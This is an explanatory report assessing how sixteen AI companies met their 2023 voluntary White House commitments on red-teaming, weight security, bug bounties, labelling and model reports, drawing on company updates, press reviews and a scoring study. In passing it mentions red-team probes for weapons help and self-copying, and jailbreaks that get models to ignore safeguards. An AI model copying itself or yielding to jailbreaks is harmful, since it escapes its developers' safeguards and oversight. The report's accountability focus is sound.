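# Did AI companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

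## What the companies promised the White House in 2023

The 2023 commitments are eight voluntary promises about artificial intelligence that sixteen technology companies made to the White House under President Joe Biden. They cover how companies test their AI systems, protect them from theft and misuse, and inform governments and the public about them. Biden announced the commitments on 21 July 2023, with leaders of the first seven companies present. ChatGPT was then less than eight months old, and Congress had passed no general law on AI.

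The announcement followed about two months of talks. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats. The administration also consulted twenty other countries about the commitments, according to its fact sheet of 21 July, which AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

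In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" and said the companies would implement them immediately. He also said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, regulations and oversight as well.

### Who signed

The companies joined in three rounds.

| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
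| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

The first seven companies were all building large generative models, which produce text, images or sound on request. Four were among the biggest technology firms in the world. The other three were younger: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot. Some observers objected to the choice of companies. Victor Menaldo, a political economist quoted in the NPR story *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023), warned that established firms could game such an arrangement while newcomers had no say in it.

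The September group was more mixed. Cohere and Stability AI develop generative models, but Nvidia is best known for the chips other companies use to train theirs, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI became known for preparing training data. Some of the promises did not suit these businesses well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of companies that promised to guard the inner workings of their models although they largely do not develop any. Apple signed last, after launching Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The White House called its signature further proof that the commitments were "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

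The first seven companies signed the version of the text in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and the September group signed a revision, *Voluntary AI Commitments*. In both versions, the White House listed the same eight pledges, with the same numbers, under three headings: safety, security and trust. The revision adds some qualifiers and has a different scope clause, the sentence that limits which AI models the pledges apply to.

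### Safety: pledges 1 and 2

In **Pledge 1**, the companies promised that both their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major release of a new model covered by the scope clause. Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for dangerous or faulty behaviour. For example, a biologist might try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, or a security researcher might test whether it will write working attack code.

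The White House listed five areas that deserved "significant attention":

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- hacking ability;
- what a model can do once it has access to other software or to physical equipment;
- whether a model can make copies of itself;
- harms to society such as bias and discrimination.

Under this pledge, the companies also promised to advance research on AI safety, including interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. At the time of the announcement, NPR found no clear outline of which independent experts would do the outside checks or how they would be chosen. It could point to one concrete event, a hacking convention in Las Vegas the following month where Google, OpenAI and others would let outsiders attack their systems.

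In **Pledge 2**, the companies promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about risks they had found, dangerous or "emergent" capabilities (abilities nobody set out to build into a model), and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The most concrete part is a promise to set up or join a forum where companies could agree on shared safety standards. The White House named the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as an example of such standards.

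### Security: pledges 3 and 4

In **Pledge 3**, the companies promised to protect model weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer adjusts during training until the model's output is good enough. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and monitoring don't apply. The White House called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system" when it announced the second round.

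The companies promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. This meant giving access only to employees whose jobs require it, keeping the weights in a secure computing environment, and running a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to leak or sell the weights. Under the pledge, a company may still publish weights on purpose, as Meta did with its Llama models. The White House was concerned about weights getting out unintentionally or before the company has considered the security risks.

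**Pledge 4** deals with flaws that remain after testing. The companies promised to give outsiders a reason to look for weaknesses in their AI systems and report them, either through new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Software companies had long used bug bounties for ordinary security holes, such as a bug that lets a stranger read someone else's email. AI systems can also have what the White House called "unsafe behaviors", where the software runs exactly as its engineers wrote it but the model still gives a user something harmful.

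### Trust: pledges 5 to 8

The third heading takes in half of the commitments, and the most varied half.

Under **pledge 5**, the companies promised to develop ways for people to tell whether a picture, video or sound recording came from an AI system. The White House named two techniques, provenance data and watermarks. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records where it came from, much as a digital photograph carries the date and the camera model. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound wave, which software can detect but a viewer or listener normally cannot. Either had to identify the service or model that made the content, but did not have to identify the user who asked for it. The companies also promised to build tools for checking whether an item came from their own system, and to work with standards bodies on a common technical framework. The pledge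 does not cover written text or anything obviously artificial, such as the stock voice of a digital assistant.

In **Pledge 6**, the companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model within the scope clause. Each report was to describe the model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. It was also to cover the safety evaluations, the model's effects on matters such as fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing, but could omit findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. Developers usually publish this material alongside the model in a document called a model card or system card, which can run from a page or two to well over a hundred.

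**Pledge 7** covers research on the harm AI can do to society, with bias, discrimination and privacy as the main examples. The companies also committed "generally" to advancing safety research, protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams, who write and enforce the rules against misuse of a company's products.

In **Pledge 8**, the companies agreed to support the development of advanced AI for problems such as climate change, early cancer detection, and cyber threats. They also promised to support education and training to help students and workers benefit from AI, and to help citizens understand the technology and its limits.

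### What the document left out

The companies were taking on the commitments "immediately", in the words of the White House document, but none of the eight pledges sets a deadline for work such as building a watermark or opening a bounty programme. It is hard to imagine a deadline for research on societal risks. The pledges also don't cover the data on which companies train their models, a gap that the law firm Kelley Drye noted soon after the announcement.

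Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their promises, either. In its fact sheet of 21 July, the administration promised only to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, went further and told NPR that the federal government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, though he conceded that legislation was necessary. NPR could find no exact outline of how that enforcement would work. Three days after the announcement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called on Congress and federal regulators to create enforceable rules.

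Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce the pledges under existing law. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, and it has done so when the promise was to follow a voluntary code. For example, it brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Senior people from all seven AI companies had affirmed the commitments in public at the White House, and several of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. State governments have powers nearly identical to the FTC's.

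Kelley Drye thought the promises of testing and public reporting were specific enough to act on immediately. It noted that the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary consumer, so careful wording gives a company less protection. The argument is sound but limited, because this kind of enforcement starts with evidence that a company has broken a promise, and the companies had no duty to produce such evidence for most of the pledges.

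Only pledge 6 requires a company to publish anything. Pledge 1 includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, but that disclosure belongs in the pledge 6 reports. A company could therefore fully honour pledge 3, with locked-down servers and a well-staffed insider-threat team, without any public evidence to distinguish it from a company that had done nothing. The pledge 6 reports cover individual models, and the companies never promised to report on their progress in meeting the commitments.

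All eight pledges also lack criteria for judging whether a company has done enough, according to Wang and colleagues, who ask how much internal or external red-teaming the White House wanted. The White House likewise set no minimum reward for Pledge 4, so a company offering a few hundred dollars for a serious flaw has a bounty programme, just as one offering fifty thousand does.

The companies said they intended to keep the promises in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", a sentence that is identical in the July and September texts. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. It did not specify who would decide whether a new rule covered substantially the same issues, or whether a state law or a foreign one, such as the European Union's AI Act, could end the promises.

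Biden built on the commitments with an executive order on AI in autumn 2023. President Donald Trump later rescinded that order, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were never undone. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on "self-policing", which the Associated Press described in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

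No official body monitored the pledges, so companies, journalists and researchers made their own assessments. At least eight signatories have published accounts of their own progress. For an anniversary review in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked each of the first seven companies what it had done about each pledge. Other press audits followed that year, including Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* and Miller's *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024). Of these assessments, only the scoring study by Wang and colleagues covers all sixteen companies. They broke the eight pledges into thirty yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had made public by the end of 2024.

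## The case that the companies kept most of their promises

Most of the evidence that the companies kept their promises comes from the companies themselves. From autumn 2023 they built up a long list of things they had done, through progress reports and answers to journalists and researchers. The Biden administration was pleased with the list. Even Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who criticises the companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often in a weak form.

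### What the companies reported

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published their first progress reports in autumn 2023, about three months after signing. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* covers the pledges in order. For pledge 1, Google reported that it had set up a dedicated AI red team and joined the public test at DEF CON, the hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people looked for faults in the leading language models. It also ran a session alongside the convention for 30 expert bug hunters, and an internal one that produced over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. For pledge 5, it had released a trial version of SynthID, a tool that hides a watermark in AI-generated images.

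Other entries had less substance. Google wrote a single list for pledges 6, 7 and 8, and some of the work it cited there predated the commitments, such as the AI principles it adopted in 2018. It also mentioned more than $12 million in rewards for people who found security flaws, but it had paid that money the year before it signed, for flaws in its products generally.

In *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), Microsoft matched each of its steps to a commitment. It had enlarged its red team, which is independent of the staff who build the products, and the team had tested Bing Image Creator, which now attached to its pictures a notice that AI had made them. Microsoft had also given research grants to 125 new projects at 75 institutions. In May 2024 it published its first annual report on its whole responsible AI programme, which it described as a step beyond the White House commitments.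 That is fair, since no signatory had promised to report on its own progress. Nguyen (2024) reported in Quartz that Microsoft's responsible AI team grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023.

OpenAI gave the most detail about testing. In October 2023, OpenAI (2023) described how outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons, hack, or copy itself, and what risks arose when it used other software. These are four of the areas in pledge 1, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, four months before it signed the commitments. The first major model it released under the commitments was the image generator DALL-E 3. OpenAI had its own staff and outside experts check whether DALL-E 3 would draw instructions for making weapons, and it published a system card before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not finished work on pledge 5. It was still comparing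 techniques for labelling its output, and was testing a tool internally for recognising DALL-E 3 images.

Fifteen months later, in December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories to ask what they had done about each pledge, and the Brennan Center (2025) published the replies. OpenAI was by then attaching provenance data to every DALL-E 3 image and every video from its Sora model. Google had extended SynthID from images to audio, text and video. This is the most persuasive material in the companies' own accounts because it can be compared with the 2023 reports, which show that OpenAI filled a gap it had admitted to.

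OpenAI could also point to outside testers. More than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, and the US and UK government AI safety institutes had early access to a research version of its o1 model. In the updates that Miller collected in November 2024, Anthropic said that the British institute had tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and shared the results with its American counterpart. These claims about government testing carry more weight than a company's description of its own exercises, because the institutes could contradict them.

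Amazon reported mostly on particular products. In *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), it described several rounds of red-teaming on its Titan Text model and an invisible watermark, on by default, in every picture from its image generator. In the company's statement for the first anniversary, David Zapolsky listed more than 70 responsible AI features, more than 500 papers, studies and blog posts, and more than ten "service cards" that explain the limits of its AI services to customers. The first two figures are "to date", so they include any work from before July 2023.

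#### The later signatories

Some of the companies that joined in September 2023 had more work to do to meet the pledges. Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and set up an internal red-teaming programme that June. It also tags the images and video that customers make through its programming interface with the name and version of the model, which is close to what companies promised in pledge 5. Stability AI took these steps after it signed, and they are definite enough that it is clear whether a company has taken them.

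Salesforce, which sells business software, published a report on all eight pledges in autumn 2024. It had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, and it credited this work with a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe output from one marketing feature. That figure measures an effect, though only in one feature, whereas most of the companies' figures count activities such as exercises held or papers published. Salesforce's summary was weaker on pledge 5, which was meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. It cited more than 350 ethics reviews of the company's AI products, which may well have improved them but would not serve that purpose.

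Palantir told the Brennan Center that it had tried to carry out "the spirit of these commitments", because building large models is not its main business. It had already been running a bug bounty since 2019. For a company like this, several of the pledges were easy to keep or barely applied.

Inflection's reply fits the favourable view least well. In January 2025, a year and a half after signing, the company had no formal watermarking system. It was "exploring ways" to bring in independent experts to evaluate its models, and it planned to publish regular reports on what its systems could do. Less than two months earlier, its chief executive, Sean White, had told Miller that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming". Both statements may be accurate, but the earlier one gives a better impression of Inflection's testing than the later reply supports.

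#### Progress and fulfilment

Google, Amazon, Salesforce and Stability AI all described what they had achieved as "significant progress". Companies sometimes claimed more, as when Aleksander Madry of OpenAI, in a written statement to the Senate, called the company's work on catastrophic risks one more way in which "we are meeting our voluntary commitments". But they usually claimed only progress, which is a modest claim. The document sets no deadlines or criteria, so a company can make progress on a pledge for years without reaching a point where anyone could call it kept or broken.

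The companies' defenders can fairly answer that several pledges required only progress. In Pledge 2, for example, the companies promised to "work towards" sharing information. On that reading, a company that keeps adding to its list is fulfilling its pledge.

### The administration's verdict

The White House spoke favorably of the companies' record. In July 2024 a spokesperson said that the administration was grateful for the progress the companies had made, as Heikkilä reported in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Two months later Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said at an event in Washington that the companies had committed to publishing a model card with each major new system, a commitment they "have lived up to", according to Miller. He also called the commitments a much-needed source of information about the industry.

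Buchanan's remark is the clearest official statement that the companies had kept a promise, and it covers one of the eight pledges. The administration had negotiated the commitments, wanted them to succeed and did not monitor them, so its praise adds little to the companies' own accounts.

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, the companies had an opportunity to drop their commitments. For FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, reporters asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises to Biden. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent more general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. None of the companies quoted said it was dropping the commitments, but only three said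 directly that they still stood by them.

### The anniversary review

The anniversary review in *MIT Technology Review* is the most careful assessment on the favourable side and the only one to grade each pledge in words. It gives one grade per pledge for the companies as a group. Heikkilä questioned seven companies, of which six replied and Inflection declined. She then had outside experts read the replies. They included Merve Hickok, an AI policy specialist who teaches at the University of Michigan, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later co-wrote the scoring study.

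| Pledge | Subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming before release | Good |
| 2 | Sharing information about risks | More work needed |
| 3 | Protecting model weights | Good |
| 4 | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | More work needed |
| 5 | Labelling AI-generated images, video and audio | Good |
| 6 | Public reports on new models | More work needed |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | Very good |
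| 8 | AI for social benefit | Very good |

Five of the eight grades are "good" or better. Heikkilä found that the companies had made welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but with large caveats, as they had not brought about meaningful transparency or accountability.

The three lower grades all went to pledges about exchanging information with outsiders, whether by warning governments and rivals, taking reports of flaws from the public, or publishing accounts of a model. The companies did better on work they could largely organise themselves.

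The two highest grades went to pledges 7 and 8, which were the easiest to keep. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had large research departments long before 2023, so they could satisfy both pledges by continuing their existing work. In its reply to the Brennan Center on pledge 8, for example, Google listed scientific achievements that included models for predicting the weather and the structure of molecules, and a detailed map of a piece of the human brain that took ten years of research. This work is impressive and falls under the pledge, but it is hard to say how much of it Google did because of the promise. Bommasani raised the same doubt about the commitments in general.

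The "good" grade for pledge 3 needs a different caution because outsiders cannot check that pledge. The grade means only that the companies described good practices. The whole review has this weakness to some degree, since it began from what six companies chose to say about themselves. Expert review helps with vague or evasive answers, but experts cannot tell whether a confident, detailed answer is true just by reading it.

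The Brennan Center accepted the same limit when it reviewed what companies had done under a separate accord, on AI and elections. It asked the companies about their work and rated it in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The center explained that it had assumed good faith, accepted the companies' written claims as truthful, and used no outside information to verify them.

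The review and the White House disagree on pledge 6. Buchanan thought the companies had kept it because they published a model card with each major system, while Heikkilä graded it "more work needed". A model card can leave out much of what the pledge asks for, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a company has to include.

Hickok's assessment was also harsher than the grades. She saw "some good practices" in how the companies treated their own products, but said they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance and the protection of rights, in comments that the University of Michigan School of Information repeated. Her criticism is compatible with good marks because she was measuring the companies against what society needs from them, which goes well beyond the eight pledges.

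### Who sets the exam

Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of California, made the sharpest objection in the review. She told Heikkilä that the companies were in effect writing the exam that others would use to judge them. A company decides what its red team looks for, how many outsiders it invites, and which results it mentions to journalists. It can still do badly on a test it chose, as Inflection did, but it has every chance to leave that test out. Miller noticed something similar in the updates that the original signatories sent in November 2024, which described tests, bounties and model cards at length but never used the word "audit".

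Defenders of the commitments usually cite their speed and flexibility. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were a good first step because companies could act on them faster than Congress could legislate, and because policymakers could see how early versions of a rule worked before writing it into law. Some evidence supports the point about speed. Four of the signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, before the end of July 2023, and Microsoft was labelling Bing's AI images by October. Congress passed no general AI law in that time or in the following year.

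Flexibility matters because the technology changes quickly. A law from the summer of 2023 that specified exactly how to test a chatbot might have been little help in testing the video generators that OpenAI and Amazon were both selling by the end of 2024. Amazon praised the commitments as "forward-looking, flexible, and durable" for this reason. Shannon Kellogg, one of its policy executives, said they had become a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.

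These are good reasons to start with voluntary promises, but they don't resolve Nonnecke's point, because a promise can be voluntary and quick to make and still name an outside examiner. The signatories disagree about outside examination. IBM's statement to FedScoop listed mandatory third-party audits among the burdensome regulations it hoped the United States would avoid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently told a meeting of AI safety experts in San Francisco that mandatory safety testing of powerful systems would be necessary within the next year or so.

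## The case that the companies fell well short

In July 2024, the same month as the anniversary review, Transformer published a harsher account of the first year and called the companies' adherence to the commitments "patchy". It relied largely on Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on safety and lists their promises. In an interview, Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but also that the companies had repeatedly failed to meet them, and gave examples of the failures.

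Pledge 4 is about problems with the companies' models, but OpenAI's bug bounty excluded them. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five areas the White House listed in pledge 1. Meta told Transformer that it had no specific test for self-replication but did assess whether its models could hack autonomously, which could be a precursor. That is only a partial answer, because the White House listed hacking and self-replication separately.

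In Stein-Perlman's other examples, companies kept a promise in a form that achieved little. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that met the wording of pledge 4 but left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI could still say that it had tested GPT-4o before release, since pledge 1 sets no minimum amount of testing.

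Grant Fergusson of EPIC, the advocacy group that had asked for enforceable rules in 2023, thought the companies had put together "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He complained mostly about the lack of evidence. Even when a company said it had red-teamed a model comprehensively, outsiders did not know what the testers had looked for or found. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doubted that anyone could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and expected to need "external assessments with teeth".

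These criticisms are specific, and Meta's reply confirms one of them. But Transformer picked its examples from a handful of large companies and did not go through the pledges one by one, so its review can't show how common the failures were. The scoring study can show this, at least for failures visible from outside.

### How the scoring study worked

Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, wanted to check every signatory against every pledge. They took phrases word for word from the White House document and turned each into an indicator, a yes-or-no question about a company. For example, one sentence of pledge 7 became four indicators covering trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and protecting children.

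Each of the 30 indicators is worth one point. Pledge 6, which covers public reports, has seven indicators because the White House spelled out what those reports should contain. Pledge 4, which covers bug bounties, has two, so a company's reports on its models count for more than three times as much as its bug bounty.

Wang and colleagues had to make 480 decisions across sixteen companies. They accepted only documents that the company had deliberately published and that the researchers had gathered by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because every company could control its own score by deciding what to publish.

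The researchers first collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards, bug bounty pages and product policies by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for anything they had missed. Using a script, they asked it what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit each indicator, and requested links. They read the linked documents themselves. They reviewed hundreds of documents but do not claim to have found everything, partly because companies take old pages down or bury important ones several layers deep in their websites.

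The search period opened more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for work it did before signing. Meta even received two points under pledge 8 for work it had described in 2022.

For indicators that concern a particular model, Wang and colleagues judged each company on one flagship model: o1 for OpenAI, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Gemini 1.0 for Google and Llama 3.3 for Meta. If a company generally does not build models, they judged a product instead, such as Scale AI's Donovan, which is meant for military and intelligence planning. They acknowledge that the pledges may also apply to the companies' other models.

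Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four researchers then discussed the other 117 until they settled on an answer. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people answering at random would agree about half the time. Most of the disagreements came from ambiguous wording in the pledges and from wide differences in how much detail companies gave about their work.

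As disagreements came up, the researchers wrote more exact criteria for each indicator, some of them demanding. To earn the point for sharing information with governments, a company must pass on non-public information through a lasting arrangement, so testifying to the Senate does not count. A training programme must be long-term, non-profit and open to all students and workers.

Wang and colleagues scored the vaguest promises more leniently, giving credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

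### How Microsoft won and lost points

For example, Microsoft earned 22 of the 30 points under these rules. Its flagship was Phi-4, its own language model.

Microsoft got one of the three points for Pledge 1. It met the first indicator because it has an internal red team that tests its latest models. The second indicator was testing by outsiders. Microsoft reported that it was building up capacity for this, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether outside experts had tested its models. The third indicator required a company to cover all the risk areas named in the pledge. Microsoft's published testing framework, PyRIT, covers many of them but leaves out self-replication, the same gap Stein-Perlman had pointed to in July.

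Microsoft did better on pledge 6. Its documents on Phi-4 describe the model's capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and red-teaming results. Microsoft had also published safety evaluations, but it lost the point for them because none dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The criteria require evaluations of severe risks, and tests for toxic or biased language are not enough. It lost another point because the researchers found nothing on Phi-4's effects on society.

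Microsoft received all four points under pledge 5. One was for a tool that lets people inspect the provenance data on images from DALL-E, a model that OpenAI built and Microsoft offers through its cloud service. An OpenAI model therefore helped Microsoft's score on labelling, while Microsoft's score for safety reports depended on Phi-4 alone. Counting OpenAI's models and leaving them out are both reasonable choices, but it is awkward to judge a company by a single flagship model when it sells both its own models and someone else's.

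The last indicator is whether a company supports efforts to help citizens understand AI. Microsoft had made a series with the comedian Trevor Noah about how AI could help with global problems, but Wang and colleagues gave the company no point because the series was a one-off.

Each indicator was scored yes or no, which was hard on some companies. Salesforce got no point for its 19 internal red-teaming exercises because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. It also got no point for its two external exercises because it gave too little information about how they worked. Stability AI got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge with other companies. Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no scoring can lose valuable information, and they published the reason for every score so that others can apply different criteria.

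### The scores by company

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% |
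| Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

These totals come from the study's revised score table. Some passages of the paper still give older figures, such as 83% for both Anthropic and Microsoft. Scale AI's total is one point higher than the published reasons support.

The average score is 53%, and no company got full marks. The six highest-scoring companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the lowest of them scored 13 percentage points above IBM.

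OpenAI missed five points. Wang and colleagues found no programme for detecting insider threats, no statement of what o1 is suitable for, and no evidence that OpenAI empowers a trust and safety team. The o1 system card discusses a number of safety problems, but they thought it did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. No company received the fifth point, which was for helping citizens understand AI.

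Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points for public reporting, but it earned none under pledge 8. The researchers found no work by Anthropic on large social problems that met their criteria, and they considered its free-standing courses on using Claude too narrow to count as education for students and workers in general. This is a poor reason to conclude that Anthropic was less careful than OpenAI, because a difference of one or two points between companies near the top can depend on a training course.

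The lowest scores are harder to explain away, though Apple has a partial excuse. It signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, while every other company had at least fifteen months. It earned its four points by joining a government-run consortium, describing what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started.

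Inflection had no such excuse, as it was one of the first seven signatories. It said its safety team stress-tested its models and that it commissioned outside experts to do the same, but it published so little about either effort that it received no points for red-teaming.

### The scores by pledge

| Pledge | Subject | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
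| 1 | Red-teaming before release | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| 2 | Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| 3 | Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| 4 | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| 5 | Labelling AI-generated images, video and audio | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| 6 | Public reports on new models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| 8 | AI for social benefit | 3 | 35% | 5 |

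The scores for pledges 3 and 5 include points that Wang and colleagues gave automatically when a pledge did not apply to a company. Eight of the sixteen companies do not develop models that generate images or audio, so they received all four points for pledge 5. This only partly explains the high average for pledge 5, which is still 84% among the companies that do make such models, higher than for any other pledge.

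Pledge 3 had the lowest average score of the eight pledges. The paper's abstract puts the average at 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. Those figures exclude three points that Palantir received automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not developing frontier models, but the average is still the lowest with those points included. Only Anthropic gave any sign of having a programme to detect insider threats, and only OpenAI, Microsoft and Google showed that they limited access to staff who needed it.

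Scores on pledges 1 and 8 both averaged 35%, although the anniversary review had graded the companies "good" on the first and "very good" on the second. The averages are lower partly because they cover a wider group of companies, but the original seven still averaged only 57% on pledge 1 and 43% on pledge 8.

The average score for pledge 2 overstates how well the companies did on the promise that mattered most, which was to share information with the government. All sixteen companies got a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

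There is a similar pattern in pledge 6, where the companies were much readier to publish some kinds of information than others.

| What the company reported publicly | Companies with the point |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on society, such as bias | 7 |
| Evaluations of severe safety risks | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

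Wang and colleagues point out that market forces encourage companies to describe what their models can do. Companies also protect themselves by listing forbidden uses. Test results are less flattering, and fewer than a third of the signatories published them.

The scores for Google, Amazon and Meta are good evidence for Fergusson's complaint about red-teaming. All three earned the point for testing their models internally, and all three described how they tested. None got the point for reporting the results, which the White House had asked for in pledge 6.

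Wang and colleagues also compared their findings with what the companies said about themselves, and found some of the claims too generous. Meta, for example, counted its public documents about its models as fulfilling the promise to share information on risks. The researchers gave Meta credit for those documents under pledge 6, but did not accept them as a substitute for sharing sensitive findings with governments and competitors. Salesforce cited its bug bounty under pledge 4 without saying whether the programme covered its AI systems.

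### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero for part of a company's promise when they did not find enough public documentation to show that the company had kept it. Sometimes they found nothing, and in other cases they found a document that was too vague or described only an intention. They say that a company may have done what it promised without publishing any proof.

A company can have good reasons for keeping quiet. Details of how it guards its model weights might help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government in confidence. The researchers answer that companies could usually say more without harming themselves, and that at least one company had met each indicator on protecting weights. Stein-Perlman similarly argued, in an AI Lab Watch post about its list of commitments, that a company that identifies a good action should take it, announce it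 and, where relevant, demonstrate it.

The rule about evidence can also make a company look better than it should. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, and the Washington Post's account of rushed tests on GPT-4o could not have lowered its score, because the account came from a newspaper and the flagship model was o1. OpenAI also received both points for pledge 4. Wang and colleagues credited it with a bounty that included model issues, citing its 2023 announcement, but Stein-Perlman said in July 2024 that the programme excluded them. The researchers awarded points for public statements they found convincing enough, and had no way to inspect the practices behind them.

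How much a zero counts against a company depends on the pledge. In pledge 6 the companies promised to publish reports, so a missing report comes close to a broken promise, unless the search overlooked it or the model fell outside the scope clause. Zeros on pledge 4 are also fairly damaging, since a bug bounty does little good if researchers don't know it exists. Pledge 3 did not require companies to publish anything, so the ten zeros there are evidence that those companies were silent about their security, not that it was poor.

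## How the wording decides what counts as keeping a promise

A missing safety report breaks a promise only if the company had promised a report for that model. Five of the eight pledges (1, 3, 4, 5 and 6) contain the words "in scope" or "within scope", so they apply only to models above a certain level of ability. Pledges 2, 7 and 8 contain no such words and applied to each company from the day it signed.

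### Which models the pledges cover

Under the White House's July 2023 wording, the five pledges covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". As examples of models that a new one had to surpass, the White House named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Under its September wording, a new model instead had to be more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced to be covered.

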